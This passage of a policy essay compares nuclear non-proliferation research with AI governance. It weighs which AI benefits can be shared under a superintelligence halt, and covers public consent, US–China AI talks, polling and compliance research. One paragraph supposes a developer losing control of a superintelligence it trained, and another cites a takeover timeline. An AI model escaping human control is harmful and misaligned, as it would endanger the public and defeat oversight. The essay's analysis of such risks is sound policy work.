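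Sanctions are the other restraint. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 made fuel rods for these reactors, so many depended on foreign suppliers. In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands over their nuclear programme. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear plants would soon provide half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced a similar threat. Both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, although they also feared losing American military protection.

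Sweden went further towards dependence on American fuel, without intending to. It began its energy programme in the late 1940s partly to produce plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its officials had concluded that light-water reactors would be cheaper than the heavy-water design they had planned. The United States kept the price of enriched uranium low to encourage such choices. But buying American fuel meant accepting American inspections, and the new reactors produced plutonium less suitable for bombs. The energy programme therefore added to Sweden's other reasons for giving up its plans for nuclear weapons.

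These restraints failed where suppliers would not use them. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired nuclear weapons while they had energy programmes. The United States did not impose sanctions on France, and it waived those on India and Pakistan when other foreign-policy goals seemed more important. South African leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue whatever they did about the bomb, so they saw little to gain by stopping.

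### How cooperation can drain a weapons programme

Hymans questions whether assistance always increases a country's ability to build a bomb, though much of the debate assumes that the recipient gets whatever the supplier gives. A reactor is of limited use to a country without people who know how to run it, and much of that knowledge comes from practice. Soviet technicians, for example, helped China's weapons project in the 1950s but did not readily share what they knew.

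Cooperation can also move talent in the other direction. A scientist from a poor country who trains abroad makes contacts there, and foreign laboratories that learn how good she is may offer her a job. If she goes home, she may be reluctant to spend years on secret work she cannot publish and her foreign colleagues consider dishonourable. She can complain more safely than a colleague without foreign contacts, because she has somewhere else to go. Her managers may respond by spying on her and others like her, which damages the trust that a large project needs.

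Hymans tested this theory on Yugoslavia under Tito. The United States, the Soviet Union and European countries gave Yugoslavia generous help, including three research reactors and reprocessing technology, at a time when controls were minimal. In 1964 an American estimate listed it among eleven countries that could make nuclear weapons or would soon be able to. Yugoslavia did weapons-related work for at least fifteen years but never built a bomb. Hymans argues that its scientists' foreign ties made them more likely to protest or leave, and that this hastened the programme's collapse.

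Hymans expects the effect to be strongest in badly managed programmes in smaller developing countries. China and India have enough scientists to lose some and carry on. There are also dangerous exceptions, such as Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch company in the 1970s, took secrets home and became central to Pakistan's bomb programme. Hymans blames the company for failing to follow basic security rules.

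### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Fuhrmann counted agreements, which covered everything from training to reactors, while Miller counted power reactors. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started to build a power reactor. They might have gained trained staff and research equipment without the large, visible, fuel-intensive industry that Miller thinks restrains a government.

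Miller's comparison group also includes countries that received a great deal of help. Israel built its reactor and reprocessing plant with French assistance, and China had Soviet assistance. Because neither had an energy programme when it pursued the bomb, Miller counts both as weapons programmes without nuclear energy. We can therefore infer little from his result about what would have happened if nobody had helped them.

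Suppliers also choose whom to help. In a separate study of the same agreements, Fuhrmann found that countries give civil nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to build ties with their enemies' enemies and, if they are democracies, to support other democracies. An ally or an enemy's enemy may well have enemies of its own, which would give it a reason to want nuclear weapons.

An invented example shows how this could mislead a researcher. Suppose 20 out of 100 countries face serious threats, and assistance has no effect on whether a country seeks nuclear weapons. Each threatened country has a 30% chance of seeking them, and each of the others has a 5% chance. If a supplier assists 15 threatened countries and 15 safe ones, on average 17.5% of the assisted countries will seek weapons, compared with about 7% of the rest. Researchers can correct for threats, but only as well as they can measure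 them. A country that already wants a bomb may also sign assistance agreements to prepare for one, in which case wanting the bomb would lead to the assistance, not the other way around.

The results also depend on how researchers classify countries, because weapons programmes are so rare. Miller treats Yugoslavia as having explored nuclear weapons without seriously pursuing them. North Korea is harder to classify, because an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there before its first nuclear test. If Miller counts it as having an energy programme, the success rate for such countries rises from 44% to 50%, and the rate for countries without one falls from 37.5% to under 29%. According to Hymans, Philipp Bleek's statistical models support neither Fuhrmann nor Kroenig, and in some of them civilian help is associated with a lower chance of acquiring weapons. Bleek suspected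 that some factor missing from his models explained this association, and a missing factor could also explain results that point the other way.

Nuclear assistance probably spreads skills and equipment, with an effect on weapons that depends on the kind of help and the conditions attached. Help with enrichment or reprocessing is especially dangerous because it gives a country the means to make material for a bomb. A power reactor that needs foreign fuel and is open to inspectors is safer, as long as the supplier is willing to cut off the fuel.

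That condition is becoming harder to meet. *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller's 2017 summary for policymakers from the Belfer Center, warned that American influence was declining as Russia came to dominate reactor exports. *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (CNAS and CSIS, 2020) predicted that sanctions would lose some force as countries found ways around them and American financial dominance eroded. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015, but Israel and the United States resorted to military force against its nuclear programme in June 2025, according to a Belfer Center task force report.

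### Sharing safety technology

Some nuclear technology makes weapons safer without making them more powerful. Even enemies have reason to share it, because an accidental or unauthorised explosion could start a war, but they have often failed to do so. Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024) that political drawbacks and fear of proliferation only partly explain this failure, and that sharing also depends on how complicated the technology is.

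A country can share a simple safety device by describing how it works in principle. In the early 1960s American officials let the Soviet Union know about electronic locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, and Soviet engineers could develop their own version without seeing an American bomb. More complex safety systems require knowledge that engineers pass on by working together, and it is hard to give detailed advice on a weapon without discussing its design. Ding argues that scientists can share this knowledge safely only after sustained cooperation has built trust. The United States shared complex safety technology with Russia from the mid-1990s, when the two countries' weapons laboratories were working closely together, but withheld it from China that decade.

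Governments therefore need to build working relationships before they have to rely on them. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, reports that competition between the two countries has since derailed official cooperation, although experts from both sides met at the centre in July 2026.

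AI safety methods also vary in how much they reveal. Accident-reporting procedures and general descriptions of dangerous-capability tests reveal little. The test questions are more sensitive, since a developer could train a model to pass them, and questions about biological weapons could be dangerous in themselves. Helping a rival correct a fault in its most advanced model might require access to the model's weights and training methods. Some safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI follow people's wishes, and it then helped turn language models into successful products.

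### Ranking AI benefits by danger

The nuclear studies suggest asking whether the supplier of any AI benefit can withdraw it, and what the recipient would still have after a withdrawal. The first question matters because the threat of withdrawal helped to restrain Taiwan and South Korea. The table ranks six benefits from least to most dangerous. The order is a judgement based on these questions and assumes that the chips, models and methods are close to the best available.

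| Benefit | Can the supplier withdraw it? | What could the recipient learn or copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Future payments only | Nothing directly, but it could buy chips or hire researchers |
| Finished AI services | Yes, immediately | Answers it could use to train an imitation |
| Supervised computing | Yes, but not models already removed | Experience of training models, and any model it may take away |
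| Chips | Future deliveries only, unless the chips have a remote switch | Little about making chips, but it can use them for anything |
| Model weights | No | Everything the model can do, with the safeguards removed |
| Research know-how | No | Methods that improve every later model |

Current proposals cover most of this range. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) collects ideas from a workshop held before India's February 2026 AI summit. It recommends a shared public infrastructure that would offer computing credits, host multilingual models and train developers and government staff. It also recommends that countries commit to open-weight models, and suggests patent pools to make important techniques easier to use. It calls for safeguards so that openness does not spread risks, but doesn't explain how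 a supplier would withdraw a benefit from a country that misused it. This omission matters most for the bargain that Dennis, Manning and colleagues describe, in which a country receives benefits only while it follows safety rules.

**Income** is the safest benefit to share because it carries no technical information. A government could still spend the money on AI development, but this risk is small while exporters control the supply of advanced chips. It grows if a black market develops. Unlike sharing nuclear energy, paying a government doesn't bring in inspectors or let the donor see what the recipient is doing.

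Finished AI services resemble foreign reactor fuel in that the recipient country gets the benefit while the supplier keeps the most sensitive part of the process. Low prices could also discourage governments from developing their own models, as cheap American uranium discouraged Sweden from pursuing its original nuclear plan. The supplier can monitor for misuse and might detect a weapons project or an attempt to copy the model. But a government may refuse the service because such monitoring would let a foreign company read its officials' questions.

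The supplier could switch off a service in seconds, but the threat would be weaker if the recipient had an alternative. Taiwan had few other sources of nuclear fuel, whereas a country that loses access to an American AI service can download a Chinese open-weight model, which may be good enough for its hospitals and tax offices. Recipients can also use a service's answers to train their own models. Suppliers can make this harder by limiting the number of questions and looking for suspicious patterns, but they cannot take back answers they have already given.

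**Supervised computing**, which MIRI would offer to members of its proposed halt, gives the recipient more freedom. A university could train a model for its own language on a foreign cluster while inspectors checked the size of the training run. The supplier should decide in advance which models the recipient may take off the cluster, since cutting off access later won't recover them.

Supervision would also have to work much faster than nuclear inspection. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,000 H100 chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about 12 days. Governments spent months or years debating sanctions against nuclear programmes, but a prohibited training run could finish before they called a meeting. The cluster would therefore need to stop automatically at the limit, and the recipient could appeal afterwards.

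**Chips** in the recipient's own buildings are more dangerous because the supplier loses that control. They also give less leverage than reactors do. A light-water reactor needs new fuel every year or two, but a chip needs only electricity. If a supplier stopped deliveries and 10% of a country's chips failed each year, the remaining chips could still become more useful as training methods improved. With the threefold yearly fall in computing needs that Scher and colleagues assume, their effective power would grow by:

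**0.9 × 3 = 2.7 times a year**

After two years, the chips remaining from an initial 1,000 could do work that would have required about 7,300 at the start. An export ban would slow the country's progress without stopping it. Chips that shut down unless the supplier regularly renewed a digital licence would restore some of the leverage that nuclear fuel provided. But a government with physical control of the chips could try to disable this licence check, and many governments would object to giving a foreign power the means to shut down their public services.

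Sharing model weights is generally more dangerous than sharing chips because weights can be copied at almost no cost. But the danger depends heavily on the model. A small model that translates medical advice into Hausa may be safer to share than 1,000 chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative asks for resource-efficient baseline models that countries can adapt to health, farming and education, and many of these would not need to be near the frontier. Before releasing such a model, developers should test what it can do both as released and after further training, because recipients will be free to change it.

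Research know-how is the most dangerous benefit to share under a halt, because it reduces the number of chips needed for every later model. If a recipient leaks it, countries that never joined the agreement will need fewer chips too. Hymans gives some reason to think that knowledge is hard to transfer, and that foreign training can draw researchers to the leading laboratories instead of strengthening a rival. But a better AI training method may fit into a few pages of code, and experienced engineers could use it without years of practice. Courses on how to use AI in schools or clinics carry much less risk than training people to build advanced models.

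Even the safer benefits may be harder to control than their nuclear equivalents. Miller counts a country as a failure only if it decided to seek a bomb, not if it was merely able to build one. At least 21 countries have built enrichment or reprocessing plants without acquiring nuclear weapons. Building a bomb takes a deliberate decision, so a government can have the ability for decades and choose not to use it. But a developer could lose control of a superintelligence that it trained for peaceful purposes. Sanctions that deter hostile intentions would not prevent such an accident, so an AI bargain would need to keep recipients from getting the means to train such a system at all.

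## Whether public consent takes more time than containment allows

A ban on training superintelligence would deprive everyone of whatever good the technology might have done, so people may reasonably expect a say before governments impose one. Asking them usually takes months. Whether that delay would undermine a containment plan depends largely on what developers are allowed to do while the public decides.

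### Who has to wait

Suppose developers are twelve months from building a dangerous system and a country needs nine months to reach a decision. If developers may keep working until the public votes to stop them, a vote for a halt leaves three months to negotiate and enforce it. If they must stop until the public agrees to let them continue, a vote to continue delays the system until month 21, and a vote against building delays it for as long as the ban holds. Consultation therefore hurts a halt plan in the first case and helps it in the second. The effects are reversed for a race plan, because a leader that must ask before building can lose its lead, but gains time if its opponents must ask before stopping it.

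The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, would make developers wait. Its signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in" for lifting the ban, according to the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The institute has counted 71,390 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* mentions five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right among the signatories.

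Amodei links consent to delay less strongly. He wrote in September 2026 that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would give it time for this. But if the public eventually said no, companies might already have trained the systems it was objecting to.

The Statement also has a gap, because a government must first impose the ban. If imposing it requires public consent too, developers can keep working until the public decides. A national ban leaves foreign rivals free to catch up, so the signatories' rule supports a halt only once it binds every developer close to superintelligence.

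They don't define "strong public buy-in" either. If it meant approval in each of ten countries, one country's refusal would keep the ban in place. Someone who fears superintelligence might welcome that, but someone hoping that AI will cure a disease might see a temporary ban becoming permanent.

Governments could freeze AI development first and seek approval afterwards, much as they did with trade rules. Eight countries began applying the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally in January 1948, about two months after negotiators finished it, and governments were still applying it provisionally when the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional rules can start quickly, but they can also last for decades without the full approval their drafters expected. Setting the freeze to expire after six months unless a vote was held would prevent this, but opponents could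 then end the freeze by delaying the vote.

Announcing a freeze in advance also gives people a reason to rush before it starts. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from 31 October. The United States then set off 37 nuclear explosions in Nevada in the seven weeks before the deadline. AI developers would have the same reason to rush through their largest training runs while the public debated a ban. A government could discourage this by applying the limit from the day it proposed the ban, so that nobody could keep or use a model trained during the debate, though it would still have to find every copy.

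### How long approval takes

The table shows how long three deliberations among ordinary citizens and five US Senate decisions on arms treaties took. Each duration runs from the first session on the topic for the deliberations, and from the American signature for the treaties.

| Process | Time to recommendation | Time to binding decision |
|---|---|---|
| Irish citizens' assembly on abortion, 2016–17 | 5 months | 18 months, by referendum |
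| French citizens' convention on climate, 2019–20 | 8½ months | 22 months, by law |
| Taiwan's online assembly on AI and false information, 2024 | 1 day | Under 4 months, by law |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | – | 50 days |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty, 1987–88 | – | 5½ months |
| New START, limiting long-range nuclear weapons, 2010 | – | 8½ months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993–97 | – | 4 years 3 months |
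| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996–99 | – | Rejected after 3 years |

Several of these processes would use up the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimated. The Irish and French processes would take longer than Christiano's figure of six to twelve months until a possible AI takeover.

But citizens spent little of that time deliberating. The 99 Irish members discussed abortion on five weekends over five months. A government in a hurry could hold the same number of sessions in two weeks if it had already recruited the members and prepared the evidence. That would leave members less time to think between sessions and critics less time to spot misleading evidence.

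Online deliberation is faster still. In March 2024, when fake advertisements were a common complaint, Taiwan brought together 447 people for one day to discuss using AI against false information. The legislature passed an anti-fraud law that July. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University organised online discussions of AI chatbots among more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Countries can therefore deliberate at the same time, so adding one need not add months. But these questions were much easier than whether to give up superintelligence, and the Taiwanese participants faced no foreign rival that might benefit from their decision.

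Consultation delays an agreement only if it finishes after the negotiations. An eighteen-month public process that began alongside the talks on the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the missile treaty would have ended well before the talks did. An assembly deciding what level of risk people will accept doesn't need to know the state of the talks or the details of a secret model, so it can work separately from the negotiators.

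Ratification is a more serious source of delay because a legislature usually has to wait for a finished text. If the computing needed for a dangerous model falls threefold each year, the smallest cluster that MIRI's inspectors must watch would shrink from 16 chips to about 14 during a debate as short as the one in 1963, and to about 7 during one as long as New START's. A temporary research ban would slow that decline. Spilker and Koubi found that a constitutional requirement for more than a simple majority reduced the odds of ratification by about a third.

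The Senate's quickest decision in the table was on the test ban, which was negotiated in less than two weeks but had been under discussion since the 1950s. Governments could likewise draft a halt, and perhaps hold public hearings on it, before a crisis made them willing to sign. They would be unwise to count on a legislature starting early without such preparation. Amodei complained in June 2026 that governments' first actions on AI were at least a year out of step with its progress.

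### What approval adds to an agreement's life

Senate approval makes an American promise harder to reverse but doesn't guarantee that it will last. President Obama joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. In March of that year, 47 senators had warned Iran's leaders that the next president could cancel such a deal, and President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018. The Senate had approved the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5, and that treaty lasted 31 years. Trump withdrew from it in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, and he did not need a Senate vote to do so.

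Part of the difference probably comes from which deals presidents submit to the Senate. The next president is less likely to want to leave a deal that two-thirds of the Senate would approve, and a deal that cannot attract those votes would be fragile whatever procedure a president used. The vote itself may therefore do less to make a deal last than the comparison suggests, but trying to win it shows the other side how much opposition a promise faces.

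Irish voters approved legal abortion by 66% to 34% in May 2018, and the new law took effect the following January. The question had divided the country for decades, but the large majority made it difficult for opponents to argue that politicians had imposed the change.

Consultation can also raise expectations that a government then fails to meet. President Macron promised to submit the French climate convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to implement them directly, but his government weakened or dropped many of them. In early 2021 the convention's members rated the government's use of their work at an average of 3.3 out of 10. A government that consults people about a halt and then ignores their answer may have less public support than if it had never asked.

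### Negotiating in private

Private talks can make agreement easier without removing the public's power to approve the result. In *Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modelled negotiators who want voters to think they are loyal. These negotiators have a reason to take uncompromising positions in public, even when they think a concession would be wise. Secrecy weakens that reason, but it also makes it harder for voters to tell whether a negotiator served them or someone else. On this account, secrecy helps most when negotiators want roughly what the public wants and fear looking weak.

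Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes how a negotiator bargains with foreigners and with people at home at the same time, and can conclude a lasting deal only if both countries will ratify it. Secret talks may help the two sides find such a deal, but they may also hide the fact that one country would reject the terms.

The United States, the European Union, Japan and others negotiated the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement largely in secret from 2008 to 2010. Europeans protested against it in large numbers in early 2012, partly because they feared it would restrict the internet. That July, the European Parliament rejected it by 478 votes to 39, and it never took effect. Many opponents disliked the contents as well as the secrecy, so earlier publication might have led to its rejection sooner or led negotiators to improve it.

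The 1963 test ban combined private negotiation with public debate before ratification. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow for eleven days, after which President Kennedy argued for the treaty on television and the Senate held hearings. In American polls, strong support for the treaty rose from about half of the public in July to about four-fifths in September. Negotiators of an AI treaty could likewise bargain in private and publish the full text before ratification. Publishing the text would do little to weaken a halt, since developers must know the limits to obey them.

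### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments quickly agreed on a modest measure in September 2026. On 20 September, after talks in New York, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security, as Sedensky reported in *Bessent* (2026). Both governments confirmed an incident channel within a week. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place during a round of trade consultations, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

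After President Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States and China announced that they would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and meet again by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). It remained unclear which incidents would justify using this channel for dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Xinhua, China's official news agency, still called it artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026).

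Neither the US nor China had agreed to slow down. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written as the summit ended, said the leaders had reached no formal AI agreement. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reported no major breakthrough, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

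The subjects widened in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

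Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. By 28 November neither government had explained how the pledge would work, as Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

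These talks between two governments were mostly private and needed no vote in either country. They produced a channel in days but no public limit on training in more than two months. Public consultation could not have prevented a limit, because no consultation took place. The Straits Times reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Private talks might still help later, since officials who already know each other could agree on a halt faster after a serious incident.

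### What people say they want

American opinion in 2026 was more cautious than Trump's policy. In a September poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 67% of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

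Support for a ban depends heavily on what pollsters ask. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by Mowshowitz, gives the main result of the Future of Life Institute's own poll, released with the Statement. The table compares that result with the 2026 polls and with a British survey that YouGov ran for ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban.

| Survey | People asked | Subject of the question | Result |
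|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Developing superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe, or never; 5% supported the status quo |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | More than 2,000 British adults | Banning AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |

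CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarised its own September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits Amodei's pacing better than MIRI's halt, but someone who opposes stopping "AI" might still support a ban on superintelligence, which would leave many other kinds of AI development legal. The Future of Life Institute's 64% combines people who would allow superhuman AI once it is safe with people who never want it.

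Opinion on AI differs widely between countries. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, but in a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos surveyed people online, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country's population. Views of everyday products may also be a poor guide to views of superintelligence. But a halt requires China's participation, and American support for one does not show that the Chinese public would agree.

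The US elections of November 2026 didn't directly show whether voters wanted a halt. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly, which may make legislators less afraid to restrict developers. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and a treaty would need his cooperation and the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

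### Whether support survives the costs

Most American adults support AI safety rules even when told that AI might develop more slowly. In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 of them to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. Gallup did not mention any particular loss from slower development, such as a later cancer treatment or a Chinese lead.

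In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, a result Labow (2026) also highlights in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. This is encouraging for a halt, but the poll asked about each goal separately, so respondents could call both important without choosing between them. A better poll would ask whether people would still support a halt if China might cheat, or if the halt delayed new medicines by ten years.

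Climate policy is a reason for caution about public consent, because support can fall when people consider the cost. In a 2018 survey by AP-NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute, more than half of Americans said they would pay an extra $1 a month on their electricity bills to fight climate change, but fewer than a quarter said they would pay $40. In 2021, Swiss voters rejected a climate law that would have raised charges on fuel and flights. An early poll had put support at 60%, but opponents campaigned on the cost, and only 48.4% voted for it.

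If a similar campaign cut support by 12 percentage points from the Future of Life Institute's 64%, a bare majority of 52% would remain. That might win a referendum but would give senators little reason to fear voting against a treaty. Support could fall less, because people would be making sacrifices to avoid a danger to their own lives as well as to future generations. A serious AI accident during the campaign could raise support instead.

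Some supporters might also turn against a halt because it failed to solve the problem that worried them. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. MIRI's draft would leave existing models in use, so employers could keep replacing workers with them throughout the halt. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll, Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, but a halt would leave current models available for scams and cyberattacks. A government that won approval by promising to protect jobs could lose it within a few years, while the danger from superintelligence remained.

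## Whether rules seen as legitimate are better obeyed

A government may still be able to enforce a halt after losing public support for it, just as it can tax people who resent paying and arrest people who reject the law. The argument for inclusive plans depends on the further claim that people and governments comply more reliably with rules they regard as legitimate. Researchers have studied this claim in international organisations, opinion surveys and ordinary policing. They know least about whether governments obey international rules because they accept them, which is the most important question for a halt.

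### International organisations that lost legitimacy

Bes, Sommerer and Agné (2019), in *On Legitimacy Crises and the Resources of Global Governance Institutions*, used the staff and budgets of 21 institutions from 1985 to 2015 to test whether losing legitimacy hurts them. They found that the link between legitimacy crises and resources was surprisingly weak and often differed between institutions. Criticism by elites led to deep cuts in the short and medium term, while mass protests took longer to have an effect.

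*Global Legitimacy Crises* (Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, 2022), a larger study by some of the same researchers, covers 32 organisations up to 2020. It uses news-agency reports to find the years in which public attacks on each organisation peaked, then looks for changes in the organisation's budget and staff, its formal powers, and the number of decisions it made. Crises in general had no clear effect on resources. Cuts were more likely when the critics came mainly from member countries, or when protesters and elites attacked together, but some organisations grew after these joint attacks. The World Bank, for example, cut staff after the protests around 2000 but also expanded into environmental policy. Sommerer and colleagues suggest that a crisis can prompt people who value an organisation to repair it.

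These detailed results are fragile. For resources alone, the researchers tested 16 variables over four time lags and in two directions, a total of 128 combinations. Even if legitimacy crises had no effect, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since people have more reason to protest against an organisation that is gaining power.

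Neither study measured whether member states obeyed the rules. An organisation's budget can grow while its members ignore its rules. The results count against the idea that an unpopular body soon collapses, but they are little evidence of whether members comply. Most of these organisations also gave their critics some way to press for reform from inside. Governments without a vote on a two-member council would not have that.

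### What officials think makes states comply

Tokhi, Binder and Ebetürk (2024), in *How Do International Organizations Elicit Compliance?*, addressed the question more directly by asking people who work with member states. In 2021 they invited about 12,000 staff of 35 organisations, including the IAEA, to take part in a survey experiment, and 978 completed it. Each read a description of an imaginary organisation and judged how far its members would comply. The researchers randomly varied four features of the organisation and scored the answers from −2 (not comply) to 2 (fully comply).

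| Change in the imaginary organisation | Change in expected compliance |
|---|---|
| Economic sanctions instead of public criticism of violators | +0.17 |
| All members can take part in decisions, instead of a few powerful states dominating | +0.145 |
| Its own inspections as well as members' reports about themselves | +0.08, could be chance |
| Outside experts as well as its own | +0.06, could be chance |

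Participation had almost as large an effect as sanctions, but both effects were small. The effect of participation was equivalent to moving about 7 officials in 100 from "barely comply" to "comply", a two-point change for each. All four features together explained less than 1% of the variation in the answers. Excluding officials who answered "don't know" weakened the effect of participation, which was then no longer statistically significant at the 5% level in the simplest version of the analysis.

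The officials were also predicting behaviour, and they may like to think that fair procedures work. Only 8.4% of those invited responded to the survey. The weak result for inspections is not good evidence that a halt would work without them, because the imaginary organisation in the survey had no particular subject. Inspections matter most where members can gain a lot by cheating in secret, and the survey did not include such a case.

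The experiment also compared participation with domination by a few states, but it didn't specify who could vote. A treaty that let every member speak, propose changes and see the evidence might get some of the benefit of participation, even if only a few had the final say.

### Whether a safe outcome could stand in for a vote

Supporters of a narrow plan may hope that people will accept a council they did not choose if it keeps them safe. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, tested a version of this idea on about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some participants read one favourable statement about an international organisation before rating their confidence in it from 0 to 10, while a control group rated it without reading a statement. The statements were about the United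 Nations' work on military conflicts and climate change, and the International Monetary Fund's work on financial crises.

| What people read | Rise in confidence, all subjects | Rise for military conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actions strengthen democracy | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| It responds on time | 0.46 | 0.32, could be chance |
| It meets in public | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Its actions benefit everyone equally | 0.38 | 0.29, could be chance |
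| Its actions are effective | 0.37 | 0.23, could be chance |
| All countries have an equal say | 0.26 | 0.16, could be chance |

An equal say had the smallest effect, and a timely response had one of the largest. A small council might therefore gain some public confidence by acting quickly. But the estimates for effectiveness and an equal say differ by 0.11 points, about as much as the statistical error in each, so the experiment does not show that people care more about results than about votes.

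The study by Dellmuth and colleagues also did not test whether one quality can make up for the lack of another. No participant read about an organisation that was effective but gave their country no say, and the researchers note that a failing on one quality might cancel out the benefit of another. The study used only favourable statements, and people usually react more strongly to bad news, so learning that Washington and Beijing had excluded their government could reduce people's confidence by more than an equal say raised it.

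*Communication about Procedure and Performance* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2023) extended the work to seven organisations, including the European Union and the African Union. Information about both procedure and results again affected confidence in them. More of the qualities mattered in the Philippines and the United States than in Germany and South Africa, so no single approach to legitimacy is likely to work in every country.

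A safe outcome could probably partly make up for the lack of a vote, but the benefits of a successful halt would be hard to see. People would more easily notice public meetings or published inspection results, and public meetings had a clear effect even in the questions on military conflict.

### Fair treatment and obedience to the law

Confidence in an organisation is an opinion, and people may obey an authority they distrust. The best-known research on behaviour is by the American psychologist Tom Tyler. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago, and about half of them again a year later, about how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and what they thought of the police and courts. People who saw the authorities as legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, and people were more likely to see them as legitimate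 if the authorities had treated them fairly. Tyler (2015), reviewing later research with two colleagues, concluded that legitimacy affects compliance and cooperation at least as much as the fear of punishment does.

The main weakness of this research is that most of it is observational. Someone brought up to respect rules may both trust the police and keep to the speed limit, even if neither causes the other. Nagin and Telep (2020), in *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, argue that people's views of the law come from a lifetime of family, community and cultural influences, so a few polite encounters with officials are unlikely to change them much. They found no good evidence that policies to make policing fairer had reduced lawbreaking by making people see the police as more legitimate.

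Other evidence is more favourable to Tyler. Across 64 studies from 1990 to 2018, belief in the law's legitimacy predicted compliance, and this held when only studies that followed people over time were analysed. Fair treatment also predicted belief in legitimacy, but it had no reliable direct effect on compliance in those longer studies. Posch tested cause and effect with a randomised trial in Scotland and several online experiments, and concluded that fair treatment was central to how contact with the police shapes people's attitudes.

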